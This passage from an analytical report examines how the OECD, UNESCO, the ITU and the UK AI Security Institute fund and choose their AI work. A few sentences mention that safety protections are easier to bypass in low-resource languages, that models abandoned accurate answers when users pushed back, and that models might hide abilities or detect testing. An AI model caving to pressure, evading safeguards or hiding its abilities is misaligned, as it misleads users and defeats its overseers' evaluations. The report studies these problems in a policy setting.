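In a white paper (United Nations, 2024), the working group argued for its own role. It recommended a "networked approach" that would build on existing UN initiatives, expand observatories on AI, present the agencies' instruments as a combined toolbox and invest in more in-house experts. Two senior UN management committees had requested the paper, so the agencies didn't simply assign themselves the task. But they were surveying their own work, and they concluded that it should continue with more resources. This fits the pattern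 Barnett and Finnemore describe, though the agencies could also be right about their own experience.

The OECD has also been trying to reach more countries and companies. Its work plan for GPAI includes an AI policy toolkit that it is developing with countries "beyond GPAI's direct membership", and version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework is aimed at smaller companies. Both moves would help it become more central to the field, whereas in health it lacked partners outside rich countries. They could also be ordinary responses to feedback, since Bogen and colleagues had found that small companies struggled with the framework's original questions.

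### Waste or backup?

Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions without a clear hierarchy a *regime complex*. Roberts and colleagues describe the one for AI as weak, because its members have some links but mostly work separately. They don't object to separation when the work is unrelated, as with talks on autonomous weapons and a technical committee's advice to businesses. They see harm when several bodies do the same job, such as writing authoritative principles, and governments can choose the least demanding version. They would rather strengthen and coordinate the existing institutions than create a grand new one.

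Overlap also creates extra work for governments and companies. A small foreign ministry may have one official for all of digital policy, and that person can't prepare properly for the OECD, the ITU, UNESCO and the dialogue. A company that files a Hiroshima report still has to satisfy the EU's AI Act separately. G7 governments anticipated this and had the OECD map existing reporting schemes in 2024 to limit duplication.

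The case for overlap goes back to the American political scientist Martin Landau, who argued in 1969 that public administration, like an aircraft, is safer with spare parts. Suppose that each of two bodies has a probability *p* of missing a serious problem, and that *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. The probability that both miss it is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

Suppose each body has a 30 percent chance of missing a problem. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 9 percent. If the correlation between their failures is 0.5, that chance is almost 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the benefit of a second body depends on how independent its failures are from the first's. An OECD report and a UN panel that consult the same experts and rely on the same company disclosures will tend to miss the same things.

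Health policy shows the benefit of having a second organisation that can do the same measurement. When some governments lost confidence in the WHO's figures, they moved the work to the OECD, and better comparisons of rich countries' health systems followed. The drawback was that the governments able to do this were powerful, and they chose an organisation that most countries can't join.

Wider membership is the stronger argument for the UN bodies. Only organisations in OECD countries, GPAI countries or places that have signed up to the OECD's AI recommendation can file a Hiroshima report. China is in none of these groups, so the framework leaves out companies based in one of the two leading AI powers. The UN can include China but may struggle to keep the United States involved, since the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. Closing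 either forum to save money would be risky because neither is certain to include both countries.

Neither argument helps much with the hard problems, because these bodies overlap mostly in principles, databases, reports and meetings, and none has a laboratory to work on such problems. Another panel or observatory can provide a second reading of the published evidence, but somebody else has to produce that evidence.

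## How project money shapes UNESCO's AI work

Donations for particular projects, rather than members' dues, fund much of UNESCO's AI work. Donors usually want to know in advance what they will get and when. If funding leads AI bodies to favour work that can be counted, UNESCO is a good place to look for the effect.

### From dues to projects

Every UNESCO member owes a yearly contribution that depends mainly on the size of its economy. These dues make up the regular budget, which pays for permanent staff, official meetings and the core of each programme. The General Conference, where each member has one vote, approves this budget every two years.

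A donor that cares about one subject can bypass this process with earmarked funding. Suppose a foreign ministry has money for AI in Africa and must tell its parliament what the money bought. UNESCO staff write a proposal that lists the countries, the planned reports and an end date. The ministry accepts, and UNESCO hires people on contracts that last as long as the project. As the end approaches, the team's manager has to find more money or lose the staff. The easiest proposal is the same work in more countries, because the donor already knows what it costs and what it produces.

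In *Review of management and administration*, Goitsemang (2026) found that nearly half of UNESCO's personnel work on service contracts or as consultants. Goitsemang is a member of the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews UN agencies from outside. Accountants give each donor a separate project code, so managers can't easily move money when needs change. Donors' money also covers some staff and official duties that member states' dues should pay for, so losing a donor can damage UNESCO's core work. Goitsemang warns that UNESCO could turn into a "project factory". UNESCO's managers reply that donors and member states impose the restrictions.

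The review also concludes that donors' agendas have distorted UNESCO's priorities. It draws on documents, surveys and interviews with 149 people, who were well placed to notice such a change. But the inspectors had no measure of what UNESCO would have done if the same money had come without conditions.

### When an earmark changes priorities

An earmark doesn't always alter what an organisation does. If a donor pays for something that the members wanted anyway, the secretariat can spend its own money elsewhere. Let *R* be the money an organisation can spend freely, *E* all its earmarked money, and *E*ₖ the part that donors earmark for subject *k*. If the members would have given that subject a share *s*ₖ of the total, donors push spending on it too high when

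$$E_k > s_k\,(R + E).$$

Suppose an organisation has 100 units of unrestricted money and 100 of earmarked money, and its members want to spend 10 percent of the total, or 20, on AI. If donors earmark 15 for AI, the secretariat can add 5 from the unrestricted money to reach the amount the members want. If donors earmark 35, AI gets 15 more than the members would have chosen and other subjects get 15 less.

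Distortion probably starts sooner, because most of the unrestricted money pays for permanent staff who can't switch subjects quickly. But donors might not have given the extra 15 for anything else. In that case the other subjects lose no money, though senior staff may have less time for them because they have another project to supervise. The members' preferred share is also hard to know, since governments often fund different priorities from the ones they vote for at the General Conference.

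Researchers have better measurements of how earmarking affects performance than of how it affects priorities. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) argues that the extra reporting donors require makes projects more expensive to supervise and makes them perform worse. It tests this on 7,571 projects at the World Bank and five other development organisations, and finds that earmarked funding reduced both cost-effectiveness and project performance. *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?* (Reinsberg and Siauwijaya, 2024) compares whole organisations and finds that those with more earmarked money scored worse on how well they ran their internal processes.

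Badly run organisations might attract more earmarks because donors don't trust them with unrestricted money, and that would produce the second result even if earmarking did no harm. The first study is less open to this objection because it compares individual projects and uses a statistical method meant to separate cause from effect. However, most of its evidence comes from development banks, whose work on roads and loans is very different from writing a report on AI ethics. Neither study shows that earmarks draw an organisation into a new field, and Liu's hiring data gave no sign that climate money arrived before the climate jobs.

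### UNESCO's budget and the American withdrawal

The approved budgets that Goitsemang compiled show how far the balance has moved.

| Two-year budget | Members' dues | Voluntary contributions | Voluntary share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | $653m | $463m | 41% |
| 2016–2017 | $667m | $392m | 37% |
| 2020–2021 | $535m | $768m | 59% |
| 2024–2025 | $685m | $1,090m | 61% |

Donors tightly earmark about 85 percent of UNESCO's voluntary funding. For 2024 to 2025, that comes to roughly $926 million, more than the total dues from member states.

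Goitsemang traces UNESCO's dependence on voluntary money to 2011, when the United States stopped paying because UNESCO had admitted Palestine as a member. UNESCO lost about 22 percent of its regular budget, cut $188 million over the next two years and sought voluntary contributions. The figures only partly support this account. Planned voluntary contributions rose briefly, then fell below their pre-2011 level by 2016 to 2017. Nearly all the growth came later, under a director-general who took office in 2017 and wanted to raise UNESCO's global standing. The secretariat's fundraising may therefore explain more of the growth than the loss of American money does.

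The United States rejoined in July 2023, then announced two years later that it would leave again. Under UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on the last day of the year after notice is given, so the country remains a member until 31 December 2026. There is little sign of a reversal. In late October, Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was withdrawing from more than 30 UN bodies and had delayed or stopped payments to some.

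UNESCO's General Conference set a ceiling of $610 million for the 2026 to 2027 regular budget, but it also asked for a plan to spend only $534.6 million if the departing members don't pay their 2026 dues, according to a budget paper from the IOC, UNESCO's ocean science commission. The lower figure matches UNESCO's budget for 2020 to 2021, during the United States' last absence. If voluntary contributions stayed at their 2024 to 2025 level, they would make up 67 percent of voluntary and regular funding combined. But managers warned Goitsemang that contributions could shrink after a record $496 million in 2024.

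The cut falls on UNESCO's core budget, while the main named donors to its AI assessments are Japan, the European Commission and a private American foundation. A government's withdrawal from UNESCO doesn't stop any of them from paying. The ocean commission is more exposed to the cut. Its slides, *Update on the Programme & Budget 2026-2027*, show its allocation falling by 23 percent under the smaller plan and include a request for $1.5 million of surplus money for ocean observations and tsunami preparedness. Long-term ocean measurements are useful but give ministers little to announce. AI projects could become a larger part of UNESCO's work because their funders are staying, even if nobody decides that AI should take priority over tsunami preparedness.

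### The Recommendation and the readiness assessments

UNESCO's members formally authorised its work on AI ethics. In November 2019 the General Conference instructed the director-general to prepare an "international standard-setting instrument", and in November 2021 all 193 members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It sets out non-binding principles such as fairness, safety and human oversight, and recommends that governments act on them in areas including data, education, gender, health and the environment. It also opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Most of it concerns how people should build and use AI, and it offers no method for assessing whether an advanced model is safe.

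The Recommendation also called for a readiness assessment, which examines a country, and an ethical impact assessment, which examines a particular AI system that somebody wants to use. UNESCO launched both tools in Prague in December 2022.

A readiness assessment covers a country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technical infrastructure. Assessors ask, for example, whether ministries share data under a common framework, how much the country spends on research, and who has an internet connection. In Kenya, 44 percent of people in urban areas were online, compared with 17 percent in rural areas. In South Africa, 15 percent of people had basic computing skills. Indonesia spent 0.2 percent of its national income on research and development. The assessors also consult officials, companies, academics and campaigners, and the final report includes policy recommendations.

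UNESCO usually shares the work of an assessment with the government and a local contractor. In Chile, the first country to finish, it hired the consultancy Foresight, which worked with the science ministry and took less than a year, according to indicelatam.cl. In India the partner was a law firm, and Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* says the assessors consulted more than 600 people. The arrangement draws on local knowledge at a modest cost. But UNESCO needs the goodwill of the government it is assessing, which is also its partner in the work, so a very harsh report is unlikely.

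UNESCO (2025) told a UN commission on science and technology that the assessment was under way in more than 70 countries by November 2025. The submission doesn't say how many assessments were finished. The UN Development Programme (UNDP), which runs a similar scheme, does publish a total. *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (UNDP, 2026) draws on 26 completed country assessments and mentions 10 more in progress. Countries can therefore get advice on their readiness for AI from two UN agencies, even though UNESCO co-leads the UN group meant to coordinate such work.

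Three donors account for much of UNESCO's total:

| Donor | Countries | How the work grew |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | 15 | 4, then 5, then 6 |
| Government of Japan | 24 | 6 pilots, then 12, then 6 |
| European Commission | 18 | One project |

If no country appears twice, these donors paid for assessments in 57 countries. UNESCO doesn't publish the overlaps or the cost of each assessment. Japan's money went to Africa and small island states, with a particular focus on gender inequality. The foundation's money went first to Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. UNESCO's members collectively asked for the tool, but donors had a good deal of influence over which countries used it first.

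The McGovern projects follow the renewal pattern closely, with three phases that each added a few more countries. But the third phase also funds a synthesis of the finished assessments, improvements to the method and follow-up work. Project donors will evidently pay for some learning if staff ask for it. They also pay for things with more obvious publicity value. UNESCO set up a prize for research on AI ethics with Uzbekistan, and planned to announce the first winners in Samarkand, at a General Conference that Uzbekistan was hosting.

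### What changed afterwards

Chile is UNESCO's main example of an assessment that led to action. The 2025 submission says that "after conducting" the assessment, Chile adopted a cybersecurity law, created an agency to enforce it, set a technical standard for open data, and relaunched a website for public datasets. The phrase suggests that the assessment caused these changes, but the submission doesn't say so directly. Chile's government had sent the cybersecurity bill to Congress in March 2022, nine months before UNESCO launched the assessment, so the law can't have originated there, although the assessment may have helped ministers argue for it.

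A better example is Chile's national AI policy, which UNESCO had set out to help revise. The government published an updated version in May 2024, a few months after the assessment, and sent Congress a bill on AI at the same time. To find out how much UNESCO contributed, a researcher would have to compare the assessment's recommendations with drafts of the policy written before and after the assessment, and preferably with policies from similar countries that had no assessment.

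UNESCO doesn't seem to have published an independent evaluation of this kind for its AI ethics work. Its general record on measuring results is weak. According to Goitsemang, UNESCO's internal auditors keep finding poor performance indicators and vague explanations of how projects are meant to work. UNESCO carried out no mid-term evaluation of its current strategy (2022 to 2029), and a 2024 progress report relied on self-assessment. Its budget documents are only now starting to include indicators for outcomes rather than activities. Staff can report how many countries have started an assessment, but not how many have improved their AI policy as a result.

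Goitsemang proposes giving priority to flagship programmes with a clear purpose and proven impact, because programmes such as World Heritage sites do better at delivery, visibility and fundraising. This might reduce the number of small, scattered projects. It could also worsen the bias towards visible work, since a programme that attracts attention and money will look like a flagship even if it has achieved little.

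### Basic capacity comes first

UNESCO has a strong defence against the charge that it neglects hard problems, because alignment was never part of its mandate. Alignment researchers would probably do worse work at UNESCO than at the British institute, as companies have little reason to give UNESCO early access to their systems.

Many of its members also have more immediate needs than advice on controlling superhuman systems. A government can't supervise a hospital's use of AI if its ministries have no rules for sharing health data. Senegal's assessment found that farming tools built on data from French-speaking cities failed in the countryside and in local languages. Such problems already affect people and need to be identified.

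This work also bears on safety. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that people can bypass models' safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Testing for this requires native speakers, and UNESCO has better contacts with them than most laboratories do. UNESCO has also begun to test models itself. In November 2026, it and University College London reported the results of questioning 15 models about climate policy. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly challenged the models' answers, and one test found lower average accuracy in Swahili than in English, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026). The study was a convenient announcement for a climate summit, but it also provides some evidence about whether models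 stick to the truth under pressure.

The defence is a good answer to the complaint that UNESCO does no alignment research, but a weaker one to complaints about tasks UNESCO did accept, such as helping governments apply the Recommendation and finding out whether that help made a difference.

### Looking for displacement

If UNESCO's staff never worked on alignment, project money can't have drawn them away from it, but UNESCO's projects could still have diverted donors' money. To show this, a researcher would need evidence that a donor considered paying for technical safety research and chose readiness assessments instead. That seems unlikely for the European Commission, whose contribution came from its department for international partnerships. Without UNESCO, that department would probably have funded some other aid project. A private foundation has more freedom in what it funds, so its internal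 records would be more informative.

Governments' attention is harder to trace. A minister who has published a readiness report with a UN logo may feel that the country has dealt with AI safety. Evidence that UNESCO distracts governments from hard problems would include governments citing their assessments as a reason not to join or fund technical testing, or officials moving from technical work to managing the assessment. Without such evidence, the claim is speculation.

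The Recommendation's two tools, the readiness assessment and the ethical impact assessment, allow a fairer comparison because the same members asked for both and UNESCO launched them on the same day. The impact assessment is harder to do, since somebody has to examine a real system and predict how it will affect people. By late 2025 the readiness assessment had reached more than 70 countries, while a project in 18 countries was still piloting the impact assessment alongside it. Donors may prefer a product they can count by country, which would explain the gap. But it may just be sensible to check a country's laws and institutions before examining its AI systems, and a government that has bought few such systems has little to examine. If the order of the work explains the gap, it should narrow over the next few years. If it doesn't, donors' preferences become the more likely explanation.

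UNESCO could also follow up on its recommendations without any scientific breakthrough. Staff could return to each country after three years and record which ones the government had carried out. If donors keep paying for work in new countries while nobody pays for return visits, project money is displacing useful work within UNESCO's mandate.

The American departure also tests whether members or donors decide what UNESCO works on, because it shrinks the regular budget without directly affecting the AI projects. Speakers at a 2025 meeting of UNESCO's governing board wanted it to concentrate on education, science, culture and communication, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board*. If members decide, AI ethics should have to compete with those subjects for the remaining money. If donors do, the AI assessments will continue while programmes that depend on dues shrink.

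## How member states limit the ITU's expansion into AI

Like UNESCO, the ITU relies mostly on voluntary contributions for its AI work. But some of its members once tried to use it to regulate the Internet, and others have watched closely for further attempts to widen its mandate.

### Who decides what the ITU does

The ITU's 194 member states each have one vote at its plenipotentiary conference, which meets for three weeks every four years. According to CTU (2026), a briefing from the Caribbean Telecommunications Union, the conference can amend the ITU's constitution and adopts its strategic and financial plans. It also elects the secretary-general, four other senior officials and the 48 governments on the Council, which supervises the ITU between conferences.

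Governments have unequal influence over the ITU's funding because each one chooses, within limits, how many "contributory units" to pay. Each unit costs 318,000 Swiss francs (CHF) a year. A rich member that dislikes the ITU's direction can therefore pay less without leaving. If it gave up four units, the ITU would lose almost CHF 1.3 million a year.

Companies and universities can also join the ITU, but they pay fees without getting a vote at the plenipotentiary conference. ITU's *Draft Financial Plan for 2028-2031* (2026) projects about CHF 28 million from companies and similar members over two years, and about CHF 226 million from governments. Companies have more influence in the study groups, where their engineers write technical standards with government officials. These standards are voluntary unless a national law requires them. A study group can begin work on AI in mobile networks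 without waiting for a plenipotentiary conference.

### The 2012 treaty conference

In December 2012 the ITU's members met in Dubai to update the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how countries connect and charge for international calls. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the treaty to cover parts of the Internet. They dropped their boldest proposals, but the final package still included articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and a non-binding resolution about the Internet. The United States, Japan and most European countries refused to sign. Of the 144 countries entitled to sign, 89 did so at the conference.

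Many of the developing countries that signed the treaty at the ITU's 2012 Dubai conference had commercial worries, such as the income their telephone companies were losing to Internet calls. Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, described the conference in a 2024 article for the Washington think tank CEPA as an authoritarian attempt to impose a censored Internet, but that description fits only some of the governments involved.

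The revised treaty binds only the countries that accept it, and the others continue to apply the 1988 version. So a majority at the ITU can pass a text but can't make the minority follow it. A treaty on connecting networks is also much less useful without the countries that own many of the largest networks. A large enough minority therefore has something close to a veto over treaty changes, though no formal right to one.

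Opponents can also try to stop a change before negotiations begin. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) asked members to leave the ITU's constitution and accompanying convention unchanged, arguing that governments could change policy more easily by other means. The main alternative is a resolution, which directs the ITU's work without each country having to ratify it. Members can narrow or widen a resolution at the next conference.

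### AI for Good came before the mandate

AI for Good, which the ITU launched in 2017, is best known for its annual summit in Geneva, but it also runs competitions, training and almost daily webinars. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) reports that the 2025 summit and a UN meeting on the information society drew a combined total of more than 11,000 people from 169 countries. eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026) reports that the combined total passed 12,000 in July 2026.

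ITU member states first passed a plenipotentiary resolution devoted to AI in 2022, five years after the programme began. *Resolution 214* limits the ITU's AI work to what is "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) and "within its mandate and core competencies". Under the resolution, the ITU should use AI to make networks more efficient and help build networks that can support AI services. The resolution also acknowledges the AI work of UNESCO, the OECD and other bodies.

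However, the same resolution instructs the secretary-general to continue working with other UN agencies on uses of AI for sustainable development, and gives AI for Good as an example. Sustainable development can include almost anything, so governments limited the ITU's AI work while also approving a broad programme that its staff had already built. The OECD similarly worked on health policy for years before it had a settled mandate.

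The ITU's AI resolution combined proposals from the United States and Canada with others from European governments, according to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion article on CircleID by the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski. Many of these governments had refused to sign the Dubai treaty. ITU staff already had an AI programme and would probably have continued it without a resolution, so the governments may have proposed one partly to control its wording.

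The limits have not kept the programme small. In 2025 the secretariat counted more than 100 AI activities and over 40 staff involved in them, though it didn't say how much time those staff spend on AI. The activities include an advice service for small farmers in Lesotho, planned AI clubs for schools in five African countries and a joint statement on children's rights. The ITU also has its own AI readiness framework, so at least three UN agencies now offer governments a way to assess their readiness for AI.

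The secretariat says that several ITU and UN resolutions authorise this work. The ITU's standards and development conferences have each passed an AI resolution. The ITU also helps run the secretariat for the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue, a role that followed from the General Assembly's resolution on the two bodies. If a government narrows Resolution 214, the ITU can therefore still get a mandate from other resolutions.

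### Control through the budget

Members have been stricter about money. They have kept the contributory unit at the same amount since 2006, while prices in Geneva have risen by 10.5 percent. If the unit had kept up with inflation, the ITU would have about CHF 54.6 million more for 2028 to 2031. The secretariat expected to cut staff moderately, and its draft plan contained no stable funding for AI. The secretariat also complained that three recent conferences had passed resolutions requiring over CHF 15 million that the approved financial plans did not include.

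In April 2026 the ITU secretariat asked for CHF 1 million of the previous year's savings for AI, about 0.6 percent of one year's regular budget (*Allocations of Savings Achieved in 2025 Budget Implementation*, 2026). The Council agreed to spend part of the savings on AI for Good, although the ITU (2026) describes the money as paying for short-term staff.

The same request allows a rare comparison between funding for AI and funding for the ITU's core work. Before a country puts a satellite network into service, it files the planned frequencies and orbits with the ITU so that others can check for interference. Processing a filing was taking about 14 months, and the secretariat wanted to cut this to about four. It asked for CHF 500,000 for temporary staff to reduce the backlog and CHF 1.3 million to modernise the software. Satellite filings would therefore get more than AI overall, although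 AI would get twice as much as the temporary staff.

These figures don't show that AI caused the delay. The secretariat mentions ageing software and its dependence on a few experts, and money spent on AI events might not otherwise have gone to satellite engineers. Stronger evidence that AI work displaced satellite work would be managers moving satellite staff to AI, or the Council refusing to fund work on the backlog while expanding AI for Good.

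A tight regular budget also doesn't stop staff from looking for donors. In 2025 governments gave the ITU CHF 7.3 million in voluntary contributions, UN and other international organisations gave 6.8 million, companies and similar members gave 4.3 million, and the European Commission gave 3.9 million, according to the ITU (2026). These figures are broken down by donor rather than subject, so they don't show how much went to AI. But if donors prefer projects with countable results, members who refuse to fund AI from dues may make the ITU's AI work more visible without reducing it.

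### What governments agreed in Doha

The latest plenipotentiary conference took place in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Delegations from 179 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the official record of the decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Governments agreed to advance AI standards for security and interoperability (the ability of systems from different suppliers to work together). They also prioritized technical training in developing countries, affordable Internet access, submarine cables and communications after disasters. The closing announcement did not include the outcome of the disputed proposals.

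Some of those disputes continued the argument in Dubai. Governments had submitted proposals on Internet addresses, the security of the domain name system (which turns website names into numerical addresses) and the economics of connecting networks. They also disagreed over the telecommunications treaty itself, which some wanted to renegotiate and others wanted to stop reviewing. Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa raised the question of revising the treaty in an April paper to the Council (ITU, 2026). African governments filed another proposal about the review two days before the Doha conference opened, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The Internet Society, a non-profit group that supports the Internet's existing technical bodies, opposed new negotiations because of what had happened in 2012.

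In a separate dispute over AI, six proposals would have changed Resolution 214, and Rutkowski regards five of them as modest. The sixth, from the United States, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and barred the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation or ethics. The new term followed a State Department order to diplomats in September, covered in ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). The ban would have withdrawn part of the ITU's permission to work on AI, which the United States had helped write four years earlier, in 2022.

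Such a ban would probably have ended a training course on AI governance that teaches participants to draft five-year plans. The course first ran in Geneva in October 2025, with participants from 33 countries. The ban would also have put the ITU's advice to regulators at risk, though its technical standards would have been safer. Washington's proposal might have pushed the ITU away from toolkits and towards engineering, but there is no sign that Washington wanted more work on hard problems.

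The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November, but only authorised users can open them. The public can't yet check whether the United States won any changes to Resolution 214, what governments decided about reviewing the treaty, or whether they gave AI a stable budget. The 21 missing signatures are also hard to interpret, because those delegations may have objected to the outcome, left early or lacked authority to sign. The draft strategic plan sent to Doha is public in ITU's *Report by the Council* (2026). Once the Final Acts are available, researchers can compare them with the draft to see what governments added or struck out.

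### A climate pledge and a guide for cities

Two other AI projects that the ITU launched around the time of the Doha conference suggest how broad its work has become. On 6 November, ITU's *New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities* (2026) announced one of them, a UN "toolbox" meant to keep people accountable when cities use AI.

Ten days later, while delegates were still negotiating in Doha, the ITU (2026) and the Turkish presidency of COP31, the 2026 UN climate conference, launched the Antalya AI Pledge. The pledge is voluntary and open to governments, companies and other organisations. Signatories promise to take measurable steps in areas such as cleaner power for data centres, longer use of hardware and reporting on AI's environmental effects. The organisers plan to track progress every year until 2030.

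Neither project is closely related to telephone networks, but both built on ITU study groups' earlier work on smart cities and the environmental effects of technology. In February 2026 the ITU published guidelines for measuring AI's environmental footprint, which it now wants signatories of the pledge to use. This resembles the pattern Barnett and Finnemore described, in which a definition or measure leads to further work applying it.

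Each project changes category in the two-question test depending on which part of the work is being judged.

| Activity | Result within a budget cycle? | Accepted method? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting signatures for the climate pledge | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring signatories' footprints until 2030 | Some yearly figures, but no final result | Partly; the ITU's guidelines are new and measurement needs company data |
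| Showing that the pledge reduced emissions | No | Not for a voluntary pledge with no comparison group |
| Publishing the cities guide | Yes | Yes |
| Showing that officials can catch an AI system's mistakes | Possibly, in small trials | No general method |

The pledge could become more than an announcement if signatories report comparable figures and the ITU publishes their failures as well as their progress. Even then, a company's emissions might fall only because it had planned to buy cleaner power before signing. Under the cities guide, a city can easily name a responsible official, but that official may approve whatever the software recommends. To find out, cities would have to run trials in which they deliberately gave officials some wrong recommendations and recorded how many they caught.

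### Standards for security and testing

The ITU's standards work comes closest to the hard problems. The secretariat counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, but that total includes unfinished documents and covers very different subjects. One document covers an image compression system developed with another standards body.

Some individual projects are more relevant. One study group is writing security standards for AI agents, covering threats, trust and identity. An identity standard might let a network check which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. That could stop impostors, but a correctly identified agent can still do something its owner didn't want. Other groups are working on ways to compare generative AI models on telecommunications tasks and to monitor AI systems. The ITU and its partners have also published papers on standards for detecting deepfakes,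 which are realistic fake images, sound or video.

None of these projects seems designed to find out whether a model is hiding an ability or recognises when it is being tested. But the ITU may be well placed to study whether test scores predict behaviour in use, at least in telecoms. Its members include network operators, which keep detailed records of faults. If an operator used AI to diagnose faults, researchers could compare each model's score on a standard test with its later mistakes on a live network. The results might not apply to a model that can write malware, but they could help show which kinds of test have any predictive value. The secretary-general's report on AI doesn't mention such a comparison, and companies might resist sharing embarrassing records with competitors in the same study group.

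### The secretariat's motives and developing countries' demands

One explanation for the ITU's AI work is that its staff need a new subject as telecommunications matures. The early start of AI for Good supports this, as does the secretariat's praise for the programme, in a report to the Council, for "viral moments that significantly elevate ITU’s visibility and credibility". Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the secretary-general, also lists strengthening the ITU's position on the global digital agenda among the aims of her term. The standards staff have particular reason to worry about relevance, because an industry partnership called 3GPP writes the detailed specifications for mobile networks and other engineering groups write most of those for the Internet.

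But the ITU as a whole isn't running out of telecommunications work. It has a queue of satellite filings, and the secretariat expects fee income from them to rise from CHF 16.2 million in 2024 and 2025 to 25 million in 2030 and 2031. Radio spectrum remains the largest priority in the draft financial plan, at about CHF 100 million out of roughly 323 million every two years. If staff turned to AI for the sake of relevance, they probably wanted prominence more than additional work.

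Developing countries may want AI work at the ITU because they have votes there, whereas most don't belong to the OECD. Egypt proposed an AI resolution at the ITU's development conference in 2025 and defended it through more than ten days of negotiations, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. The resolution focuses on training and technical help, which many poorer governments would struggle to afford. African countries' efforts to revise the telecommunications treaty also fit this explanation, though they concern more than AI.

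The order of events suggests that the secretariat started the expansion and developing countries later helped to sustain it. Their motives can reinforce each other. A popular training course gives governments a reason to vote for more AI work, and their resolution strengthens the secretariat's requests for money.

The available budget and staff figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. Liu's job data include too few ITU postings, and the secretariat's count of more than 40 staff doesn't show whether they organise summits or train regulators. Donor totals would be misleading even if they were broken down by subject, because poor countries may want a programme that only rich ones can afford.

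Decisions about what to cut would be better evidence of who is driving the expansion. If the secretariat mainly wants prominence, it would probably protect the Geneva summit when money is short and let less visible training lapse. If developing countries are behind the expansion, they would probably defend the training more strongly than the summit. The ITU's 2025 review assessed whether to expand, maintain or end each AI activity, so the secretariat may already have some of this evidence. Its report to the Council described dozens of continuing projects but named none that the ITU had decided to end.

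## What the UK AI Security Institute chose to work on

The UK AI Security Institute is a better case than the OECD, UNESCO or the ITU for testing whether visible work displaces work on hard problems, because alignment is part of its job, it employs people who could do the research, and it usually gets to examine new models before release.

### A remit that ministers kept changing

The institute began as a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a Downing Street meeting that year between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even the three executives. In November he announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park.

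| Date | Change | Work added | Work dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | Testing before release, safety research, sharing information | None announced |
| 2024 | No formal change | Secretariat for an international report, free testing software, a San Francisco office, grants on resilience | None announced |
| February 2025 | Renamed the AI Security Institute | Criminal misuse | Bias and freedom of speech |
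| July 2025 | Alignment Project begins | Paying outside researchers to work on alignment | None announced |
| July 2026 | Moves to the Cabinet Office | None announced | None announced |
| October 2026 | Ministers announce new AI defences | Planning for incidents involving AI agents, best practice for developers | None announced |

The renaming followed criticism that the government worried about the wrong risks. According to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*, a House of Lords committee said in early 2024 that the government's "apocalyptic concerns" were exaggerated and wanted more attention to dangers such as cyber attacks and child sexual exploitation. A year later, ministers gave the institute a team to work on criminal misuse and told it not to focus on bias or freedom of speech.

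The government didn't tell the institute to stop working on alignment. The research agenda that followed in May 2025 had three parts, which the trade association techUK (2025) lists as priority risks, better evaluations, and alignment and control. The last two contain most of the hard problems. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

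In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, the institute's parent ministry. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* confirms that responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. The institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and now has more than 100. Its budget is £66 million a year before the Treasury's extra £120 million.

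The October announcements gave the institute more to do. On the 12th, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Ministers also promised to examine how organisations could report near misses. On the same day, the institute published its view of the technical practices that AI developers most urgently need, and said it would help develop them. Emergency planning and writing guidance are quite different from research, though both draw on what the staff already know.

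The institute's leadership has changed as often as its remit. Oliver Ilott was director in November 2024, when he and Jade Leung looked back on the institute's beginnings in *Our First Year*. Adam Beaumont was director a year later, and Henry de Zoete by September 2026. Leung, the chief technology officer since 2024, gave up that post at the end of that month to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A five-year research project would have to continue through several such changes.

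### Ninety-seven posts

The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 97 dated posts from February 2024 to October 2026. Sorting them by title and summary gives a rough picture of what changed, though the institute doesn't publish how it divides its staff or money among subjects.

| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to October |
|---|---|---|---|
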